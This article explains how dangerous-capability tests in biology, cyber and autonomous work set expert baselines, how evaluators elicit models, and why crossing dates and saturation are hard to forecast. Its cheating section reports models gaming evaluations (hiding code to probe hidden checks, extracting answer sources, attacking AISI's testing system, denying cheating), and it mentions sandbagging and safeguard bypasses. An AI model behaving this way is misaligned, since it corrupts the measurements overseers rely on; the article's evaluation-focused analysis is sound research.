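# Forecasting when AI models will match experts on dangerous-capability tests, and whether the tests can keep up

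## What dangerous-capability tests are for, and why their timing matters

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would materially help cause large-scale harm, such as working out why a virology experiment failed or breaking into a protected computer network. The models tested are general-purpose ones, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent evaluators run their own. An evaluator usually keeps a collection of tests, called a test suite, to run on each new model. To interpret the scores, evaluators often compare them with an expert baseline, which is the result human specialists achieved on the same test.

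Developers need these tests because training a model on a very large body of data produces some skills that nobody planned. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made the early case for testing on these grounds in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they separated what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do. Dangerous-capability tests deal with ability. Their proposal already included forecasting. Before a large training run, developers were to test weaker models, try to predict what the new one would be able to do, and delay or pause the run if the results were worrying enough.

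### The three domains

Most of this testing falls into three domains. Biology and chemistry tests measure whether a model can supply the knowledge and practical laboratory judgment that normally take years of training. Cyber tests measure whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. The third domain is autonomous work, meaning what a model can do over many steps without human direction. It includes long programming jobs, simplified AI research, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers and keeps the copies running. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* breaks self-replication into getting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), getting computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there.

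Public tests cover nuclear weapons less often because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, notes this limit in its policy for handling severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Skills in all three domains also have ordinary uses. A model that can explain to a vaccine researcher why a cell culture died can explain it to anyone else, and security teams look for the same software flaws as attackers. A high score therefore indicates both usefulness to some users and a risk of misuse.

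### Kinds of test, from cheap to costly

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. An evaluator might show the model a photograph of a petri dish and ask which spot is contamination. Once someone has written the questions and an answer key, software can mark the answers, so testing the next model costs little. The UK AI Security Institute has two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions.

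Long written tasks require a complete piece of work, such as full instructions for growing a pure culture of baker's yeast. These are harder to mark because one missing step can ruin an otherwise sound document. The institute uses a ten-point scale, on which a score below five means an essential component is missing. It also tried some of the model-written procedures in a laboratory to check the marks against actual results.

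In an agent task, the model has to act. The evaluator gives it a goal and tools such as a web browser and a command line. For example, the goal might be to fix a bug in a small program so that the program passes its checks. A cyber range is a much larger version, a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. Evaluators plant "flags" in the network, which are snippets of text that show how far the model got. One flag might be a line in a spreadsheet on an imaginary accounts department's computer. One of the institute's ranges has nine flags, each of which takes a sequence of actions to reach.

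In expert red-teaming, specialists work without a fixed script, probing a model for dangerous abilities or for ways around its safeguards and changing course as they learn. In a harmless example, a microbiologist might spend a day asking for help with a stalled beer fermentation and press wherever the advice looks weak. This freedom is useful, but it makes the results hard to repeat. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the outcome depends on the team's members and instructions, and that a team's failure to find anything does not show that the risk is low.

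Trials with human participants come closest to measuring what people care about, which is uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. A researcher might divide a group of novices at random, give half of them a model and the other half only the internet, and see how many in each half can culture a low-risk bacterium. Bengio and colleagues explain that law and treaties rule out testing people on the dangerous task itself, so researchers often use harmless tasks that resemble it. They also note that earlier trials went out of date quickly as models improved.

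More expensive tests are generally more realistic. Cheaper tests can overstate or understate what a model can do, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives reasons for both errors. A task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train for, so scores can overstate what a model does in messier conditions. Scores can also be too low, because a model may fail when it runs into a CAPTCHA or a broken connection, and nobody is there to help it across hundreds of automated tasks.

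Developers combine the two ends of the range. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its policy covers and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have become dangerous. It reserves "deep dives" (red-teaming, laboratory studies, outside evaluators) for cases that need more evidence. This saves a lot of time until every new model scores high on the automated tests and so needs the slower deep dives too.

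### Capability thresholds and late warnings

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. It usually takes the form of an if-then commitment, such as a developer's commitment to add specified protections if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a policy of this general kind in 2025.

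OpenAI's version has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. In cybersecurity, a High model also needs safeguards before large-scale use inside the company, because a model good at hacking might get around the company's own controls. A model reaches "Critical" if its abilities open up a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model.

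Governments have mostly worked through these company policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers voluntarily committed to publishing one, and Bengio and colleagues describe European Union and Californian laws that make developers share information about risks in some cases. The UK AI Security Institute tests models against the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a more demanding approach, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, though they left open who would enforce this. Applying such a rule would require forecasting when a model will pass the limit.

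The more modest rules also depend on advance warning, because safeguards take time to build. Developers have to train the filters that screen questions and answers, and attack them to find weaknesses. Protecting a model's weights from theft may require changes across the whole company. If the warning comes only when the finished model is tested, the developer must either delay the model or release it before the safeguards are ready. A developer that releases a model by publishing its weights cannot recall them.

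Holding a model back doesn't remove every risk, because the company's own staff may already be using it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) and Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news outlet Axios in November 2026 that unreleased models were well ahead of the public ones. Outsiders can't check that claim, but Anthropic did confirm to Axios that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk.

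A developer can move quickly from suspecting that a model has a dangerous capability to concluding that it does. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. Between those dates, the company was still rewriting the policy that contains the threshold, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

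### Three dates that can come in any order

Three dates matter to anyone who relies on a test for warning. One is the crossing date, when a model is first shown to equal or beat the expert baseline. Another is the date forecasters expected that to happen. The last is the date the test stops giving information.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer be used to rank them or put an upper limit on their ability. Similarly, an arithmetic test for ten-year-olds would not distinguish a schoolteacher from a mathematics professor, because both would get full marks. Headroom is the gap between the best model's current score and the highest score the test can register. On the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions, the expert baseline was 38 percent, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60 percent higher in relative terms, or roughly 61 percent of the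 marks. Although models had comfortably passed the experts, the test still had about 39 points of headroom, or somewhat less if a few questions have faulty answer keys.

A saturated test may still provide some information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts of correctly solved tasks, which are full records of how the model solved them, help predict how it will do on harder tasks. But the prediction methods are not reliable for all new kinds of model, which limits their use as a warning.

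A test can stop serving its purpose well before it saturates. People who use it only for assurance that a model falls short of the experts lose that assurance on the crossing date, when the model matches them, no matter how much room scores have left to rise. Researchers can keep using the same test for longer to measure how much better this year's model is than last year's.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator writes a test in 2026 with 100 questions about rescuing failed laboratory cultures. Forecasters expect models to match the experts in 2029, and a developer plans to have its safeguards ready that year. The other two dates could fall as follows.

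| Models match experts | Test stops giving information | Position of someone relying on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2032 | The safeguards are ready a year early. The developer spent money sooner than it had to, and the test can still track later models. |
| 2027 | 2031 | Expert-level models are around for two years before the planned safeguards. Anyone who reran the test in 2027 knows this, and can follow how far models pull ahead. |
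| 2027 | 2028 | The same two years without safeguards. From 2028 a top score could mean slightly better than the experts or far beyond them. |
| 2031 | 2030 | The safeguards are in place, but from 2030 the test gives no help in deciding whether to tighten or relax them. |
| 2030 | 2027 | Scores stall just under the expert baseline. The forecast date passes with no evidence on whether models are closing in. |
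| 2028 | 2027 | The stall looks reassuring. Then a model edges over the line a year before the safeguards are due, by a margin that could be luck. |

A test can stop distinguishing between strong models before any of them matches the experts. This can happen when the experts score close to the maximum. If they average 95, and faulty questions keep every strong model between 91 and 94, the differences between models are mostly noise, and chance largely determines when one of them reaches 95.

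The worst combination is probably that models match experts in 2027 and the test saturates in 2028. A developer that trusted the forecast would have little reason to test often in those years. By the time it tested, its models would score near the top, and it would have no record of how fast they had improved.

### Why matching experts is not the same as being able to do harm

The date on which a model's score crosses the expert level is convenient because it is definite, but the model may become dangerous earlier or later. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, concerns what a novice could achieve with a model's help. A model might give a novice enough help to meet that threshold before it outscores specialists, or still not do so afterward.

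Someone using a model that scores well on a dangerous-capability test would still face several obstacles to carrying out an attack. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about faults in laboratory work but doesn't require anyone to do that work. Bengio and colleagues list the remaining steps as getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures, which some experts still consider serious obstacles for a novice. Experts disagree about how much these obstacles would hinder an attacker, and the evidence comes from trials with people rather than from test scores.

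The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its self-replication tasks are simplified, and that in the real world a model would have to complete several actions in sequence without being noticed. A model that succeeds at each of four steps 60 percent of the time would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), assuming the steps are independent and it can't retry.

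The version tested may also differ from the one released to the public. To measure a model's full ability, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request, whereas the released version has safeguards. It is uncertain how much these safeguards reduce the risk, since the UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. People keep finding better prompts and tools for a model after its release, so a low score today may not stay low. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

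## Setting the expert baseline

A forecaster predicting when models will "match expert virologists" has to specify who the experts are, what help and how much time they had, how the evaluator scored their answers, and whether a model must beat the average expert, the best one or a team. Otherwise, two people could agree on every test result published in 2028 and still disagree about whether models had matched the experts by then.

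Suppose a laboratory test covers three techniques, and three specialists, one in each technique, take it. Each answers 60 percent of the questions correctly in her own technique and 15 percent in each of the other two. The expert baseline is 30 percent if every specialist takes the whole test. It is 60 percent if each answers only the questions in her own technique, or if they work as a team and give each question to the right specialist. A model that scores 45 percent in all three techniques is 15 points above the first baseline and 15 points below the second.

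### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a useful case because many people rely on it. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their safety documents.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the test's developers recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate research and an average of almost six years. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and the developers removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A typical question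 describes an experiment, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. The developers left out general cell and molecular biology and a small amount of virology that they considered too hazardous.

Even here, "expert" is defined a little loosely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* describes the question writers as PhD-level virologists, but the minimum was one year of research, so some may still have been working toward the degree.

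To set the baseline, expert virologists answered questions with access to the internet. Each received only questions in their self-declared specialties, and they averaged 22.1 percent. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on the whole test in April 2025. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and o3 did better than 94 percent of them. Matching questions to specialties rules out the objection that the model only beat people working outside their field.

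An average of 22.1 percent still looks low for people answering questions in their own specialty. It is low partly because the developers removed questions that were easy to look up. SecureBio also points out that each correct answer is a consensus among a few virologists, and that individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than the developers had expected. Models may be good at identifying it because their training data contains writing from across the field.

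The scoring rule also lowers everyone's marks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the developer Reflection tests its own model on a revised VCT, describes the rule. Each question has four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 78 percent of the time will get the whole question right only about 23 percent of the time (0.78 to the sixth power). For someone who judges each statement correctly 87 percent of the time, the figure is about 43 percent.

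Those results are close to the real scores of the experts and o3. A model can therefore score twice as high as the experts even if it is only modestly better at judging individual statements. The calculation is rough because the statements in a real question are related and their number varies, but it suggests that partial credit would make the gap look much smaller.

### How the date moves with the bar

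On the same test, the date when models reach expert level varies greatly depending on where the bar is set. The dates below come from SecureBio's original results and from its later assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| What a model has to beat on the VCT | Model that did it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The median virologist | Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first to do so | Released February 2024 |
| About 75 percent of the virologists | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring 33.6 percent | October 2024 version |
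| 94 percent of the virologists | o3, scoring 43.8 percent | April 2025 |
| Every virologist who took the test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first to do so | By April 2026 |

A forecaster who predicted only that models would match "experts", without defining the term, could defend any date within a two-year span. SecureBio identified the earliest of these dates in retrospect, because it published the test about a year after models had begun to outscore the median virologist.

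Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 50% higher than the average expert, but about a quarter of the virologists outscored it on the questions they were given. Some were presumably much better than average, and others may have been lucky, because a person who answers only a few questions can easily score well above their real ability.

Luck matters most when the baseline is the best individual's score, because choosing the top scorer partly means choosing the luckiest person. If 40 equally skilled virologists each answer 20 questions, with a 22 percent chance of getting any one right, there is almost a 90 percent chance that at least one of them scores 40 percent or higher.

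Something similar may have happened on World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions in their field. SecureBio still placed the model in the 100th percentile. That seems sensible, but anyone forecasting when a model will beat "every expert" would have to specify in advance how many questions a person must answer to be included.

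A team usually scores higher than its average member because teammates can catch each other's mistakes and fill gaps in each other's knowledge. On the VCT, a team also resembles the group of experts who agreed on the correct answers. Researchers compared models with a top team only in 2025, alongside forecasts of when a model would match such a team.

The right baseline depends on what expertise the model would replace. If the concern is a novice who has no virologist to ask, the average expert is already a high standard. A model that beats one average virologist may add little to a well-funded group that has several specialists, so the comparison with a team of experts is more relevant there.

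### The newest scores and a revised test

Models have kept improving on the VCT, though more slowly than before. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent in April 2026, about eight points above o3 a year earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, scored about 54 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-5.6 Sol also outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

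SecureBio released a revised version, VCT-V2, in July 2026. It has 279 questions, of which 172 need images and 107 are text only. Reflection tested 13 models on the text-only questions, on which the experts scored 21.1 percent. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4 percent, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52 percent.

GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered different sets of questions, and GLM-5.2's set did not require interpreting photographs. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it is better at virology. For a fair comparison, both models' scores and the experts' score would have to come from the same version of the test.

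### Baselines on other biology tests

SecureBio's other tests and the two private question sets of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each have their own expert scores. These scores are not interchangeable, because they come from different groups of people and are different kinds of average.

| Test | Questions | Expert score | What the score represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, original version | 322, text and images | 22.1% | Average of virologists in their own specialties |
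| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200, text only | 33% | A score above the median biologist, with questions matched to expertise |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100, text only | 31% | A score above the median biologist, with questions matched to expertise |
| World-Class Biology | 96, free-form answers | 14% | A score above the mean of PhD-level biologists |
| AISI biology set | More than 280, open-ended | 38% | PhD holders or equivalent professionals |
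| AISI chemistry set | More than 280, open-ended | 48% | PhD holders or equivalent professionals |

A model may pass or fail depending on whether the baseline is the experts' mean or median score. If five experts score 5, 5, 10, 10 and 40 percent, their mean is 14 percent and their median is 10 percent. A model that scores 12 percent beats the median but not the mean.

*LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) covers a wider range of tests. Justen ran 27 models on eight biology tests, ten times each, to reduce the influence of a single lucky run. On the text-only part of the VCT, o3 scored about twice as high as the expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat the expert scores on three other tests: the biology questions in GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; the biology questions in WMDP, which cover knowledge related to weapons;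 and CloningScenarios, which has problems about copying and joining pieces of DNA.

Each test had its own group of people and its own conditions, so the results are not four confirmations that models had passed "the experts". But their agreement makes it less likely that the VCT result came from an oddity of that test.

Justen also found that telling a model to reason step by step did not substantially improve its scores over just asking the question. The extended reasoning built into some newer models, which gives them more time before answering, usually did help. The date when models match experts therefore depends on the models' settings as well as on the experts.

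### The two sets of AISI figures

AISI's trends report gives the two baselines in the table, 38 and 48 percent, and also a range of approximately 40 to 50 percent for PhD holders. The range describes both question sets together, so it is most likely the two baselines rounded to the nearest ten rather than a conflicting result.

The confusion comes from AISI's blog post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its text gives 40 to 50 percent as the average for biology PhD holders on the biology set alone, but a chart caption in the same part of the post gives 38 percent. Forecasters should use the two specific baselines. A model that scored 42 percent in biology would pass a baseline of 38 percent, but not one of 45 percent, the middle of the range.

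Not all the experts who set these baselines were laboratory scientists. AISI counted some professionals as equivalent to PhD holders, giving the example of someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a lot about dangerous pathogens but little about why a cell culture died. If many participants had this background, the baseline for questions about laboratory technique would be too low, and models would have passed it too early.

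AISI also set separate baselines for different kinds of question. The experts scored 44 percent on troubleshooting in biology and 38 percent in chemistry, and 42, 48 and 64 percent on three sets of image-based questions about laboratory problems. Models first beat the experts on the general biology questions at the beginning of 2024, on troubleshooting in mid-2024, and on the image-based questions in mid-2025. So even within one organization's tests, when models "matched experts" varies by about a year and a half depending on the kind of question.

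### Common faults in expert baselines

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so samples are often small. If experts' scores typically differ from their average by 16 points, the average of a sample of ten will often be off by about 5 points (16 divided by the square root of 10). The faster models improve, the less this error shifts the estimated date when they match experts. VCT scores rose by about ten points in the six months between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3. At that pace, a 5-point error shifts the date by three months, and at the slower pace between o3 and GPT-5.5, by about seven.

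Weak incentives tend to make experts look worse than they are. An expert paid a flat fee for finishing has little reason to spend another 20 minutes on a hard question. A bonus for correct answers provides a reason, but it costs more and evaluators don't always offer it.

Too little time has the same effect. A virologist with a failed experiment can think about it for days, check old notebooks and ask colleagues. One of the VCT's developers recalls routinely taking such problems to several colleagues during their PhD. An expert working alone under a time limit can do none of this, so their score may be a poor measure of how well a working laboratory would solve the problem. For some tests, particularly in cybersecurity, evaluators record how long experts take to finish a task instead of scoring them.

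Experts' use of AI is becoming another problem for baselines. After the VCT, SecureBio asked some participants whether they used large language models in their work, and all of them said no. An evaluator repeating the exercise today could not assume the same. Unless the rules banned AI tools, experts with internet access might consult the models they were being compared with.

A baseline can also change after a forecaster has relied on it. VCT-V2 has 49 fewer image questions than the original and six more text-only ones, so a forecast about "the VCT baseline" now needs a version number. The experts' answer key can change too. SecureBio noticed that models consistently disagreed with it on a few questions. If reviewers decided that the models were right, the models' scores would rise, and any expert who had given the original answer would lose a mark. The crossing date could then move earlier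 without a new test.

A forecast question that avoids most of these problems might read: "By December 31, 2028, will a publicly available model outscore at least 90 percent of a group of 30 or more virologists on VCT-V2, including the image questions, under the exact-match rule? Each virologist must answer at least 40 questions in their own specialty, with internet access but no AI tools, an hour for each question, and a bonus for correct answers."

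## Measuring models fully and recording when they passed

Test conditions affect models' scores as well as experts'. Two evaluators can get very different scores from the same model on the same test, depending on how long the model may work, what tools it has and whether it refuses to answer. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation".

Poor elicitation makes the recorded crossing date too late. If a model could have matched the experts in March but the evaluator stopped it too soon, the record might show no crossing until September, when a stronger model succeeded under the same limit. Leaked questions and cheating can make the recorded date too early.

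### Token budgets

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an agent task, evaluators usually cap the total number of tokens the model can use for reading, reasoning and writing. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in the short cyber tasks it uses to track progress, but up to 100 million in its cyber ranges, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

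AISI keeps the cap low so it can compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the newest models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Even with the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

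The cap greatly affects the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best recent models have an 80 percent time horizon of about 2 hours on these tasks with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Someone recording when a model first reaches an eight-hour horizon would count these models as having reached it with the larger budget but not with the smaller one.

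Models tend to need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that one of its ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million-token cap, every model would have failed, including those that could finish with more tokens.

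Larger token budgets have not always helped much. Older models often lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly led to more failed steps. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that this began to change with models released in November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens before any model solved them.

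Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, raising the budget from 40 to 80 million tokens would add no more than raising it from 2.5 to 5 million. If the score is still rising when the evaluator stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

A single long run is still cheap. AISI paid about $10 on average for a 50-million-token run, and never more than $60. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the cost of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with one target could easily afford that, but an evaluator who runs 100 tasks ten times each at $10 a run pays $10,000 per model.

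Irregular suggests choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Ten attempts at $5 each with one success cost $50 per success, while ten attempts at $20 each with eight successes cost $25. Past some point, a larger budget raises the cost per success because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable guide to what an attacker would spend, but it may not show the most a model can do.

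More tokens help on only some kinds of tests. On HealthBench, a test of health-care questions, every model AISI ran stopped improving within the usual token budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own results, such as in programming and hacking.

### Agent software and refusals

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, an evaluator connects it to agent software, which carries out the model's commands, returns the results and helps it keep track of long tasks. Better agent software can raise the score of an unchanged model. The UK AI Security Institute compared basic agent software with the best from outside developers on SWE-bench, a public test of software repair. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the outside software raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. It has narrowed since, perhaps partly because scores were approaching the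 test's maximum.

AISI saw a smaller gain on its own cyber tasks, where two weeks of work on the instructions and tools around one leading model raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent also needed only about 13 percent as many tokens to reach a 25 percent success rate. Basic software can therefore waste tokens that the model could have used to finish, so a test that combines it with a low token limit can underestimate the model even more.

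Refusals can also lower a score. If an evaluator marks them as wrong answers, a capable model with strict safeguards looks weak. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that models that don't refuse can match the median expert on ABC-Bench, where models write scripts and procedures for biology tasks. AISI runs its cyber tests with developers' safety filters switched off.

Even then, some failures have little to do with ability. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 test transcripts and found problems that included refusals and faulty tools.

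### Different checkpoints of the same model

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Outside evaluators often receive a checkpoint before the model's release, and a later one may be considerably better. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

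About a month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint with the same name. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A record that listed only model names would show the same model as both failing and passing.

Some of the improvement could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still get six or more of the nine successes in their 20 combined attempts about 18 percent of the time. A few failures are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time.

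A model may also recognize that it is being tested, or perform below its ability, and so get a lower score than it could.

### Leaked questions and faulty tasks

A model can get a high score on a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. If the questions and answers were in its training data, it may have memorized them. Suppose experts score 40 percent on a 100-question test, and a model can solve 35 percent of such questions without having seen them. If it has memorized the answers to 20 of them, it gets those 20 plus about 28 of the other 80, for a total of 48, and appears to have passed the experts. Keeping questions private reduces this risk.

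Faults in a test can raise or lower scores. A wrong answer key can lower them, while a program that checks too little gives full marks for an incomplete solution. Automatic markers can make mistakes too. The UK AI Security Institute uses language models to mark its troubleshooting questions, and it is still working on ways to check how reliable those models are.

### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

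Cheating has made at least one important measurement almost unusable. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) published its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, meaning the length of task the model would complete half the time. METR bases this estimate on the model's successes and failures on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

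METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden checks on its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

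| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting every such attempt as a failure probably gives too low a figure, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the ones that show where the model starts to fail. This is why the interval for the middle estimate runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

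METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon test contributed little to it. A forecast that some model would pass a 40-hour horizon by the end of June 2026 could be judged true or false depending on the counting rule.

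In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. If all of GPT-5.4's attempts had worked and gone unnoticed, its score could have been up to 14 percentage points too high.

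Cheating is especially hard to define in a cyber test, because the task itself is to break into something. AISI sets rules about which systems a model may attack, and counts any breach of them as cheating. In one test, a configuration error by AISI made the task impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's own testing system, and the attempt set off a security alert.

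AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, and people also read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. To its knowledge, undetected cheating has not raised any score it has published, though it can't guarantee this. Asking models whether they cheated is not a good substitute, because they did not reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading transcripts takes time, so this check is likely to be less thorough when a developer wants results quickly.

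### Results from the cyber ranges

The Last Ones has 32 steps spread over about 20 computers. The model starts without any login details and has to reach a protected database. In the April 2026 test, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. The average number of steps completed is useful because it shows progress before any model finishes.

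AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed this range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Willison (2026) linked to AISI's evaluation on April 30. A later AISI post reported 3 completions in 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates that post to May 13. The difference is too small to show an improvement. A model with a 25 percent chance of success on each attempt would succeed twice in ten attempts about 28 percent of the time, and three times about 25 percent of the time.

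The same caution applies to scores on AISI's separate expert-level cyber tasks. AISI's April post reports 73 percent for Mythos Preview, but The Decoder reports 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview ranks above GPT-5.5 only with AISI's April figure.

AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not plant an attack route. They spent five months on it and expected every model released in 2026 to fail it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

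On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved the simulation in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by a technical fault, and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

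The five-hour time in the headlines was from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, so a cap of 50 million would have cut off at least half of its successes.

A router set-up error made the range easier than AISI had intended. The models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, though they still had no login details. The range also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons.

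AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for an attack that starts inside the network, since a larger budget or better agent software might improve the results. But the results don't show how often the models would succeed from outside the network, and AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

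The range does show that the Astra models are much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a separate evaluation supports this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a test that involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the hardest group.

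### A record of crossings

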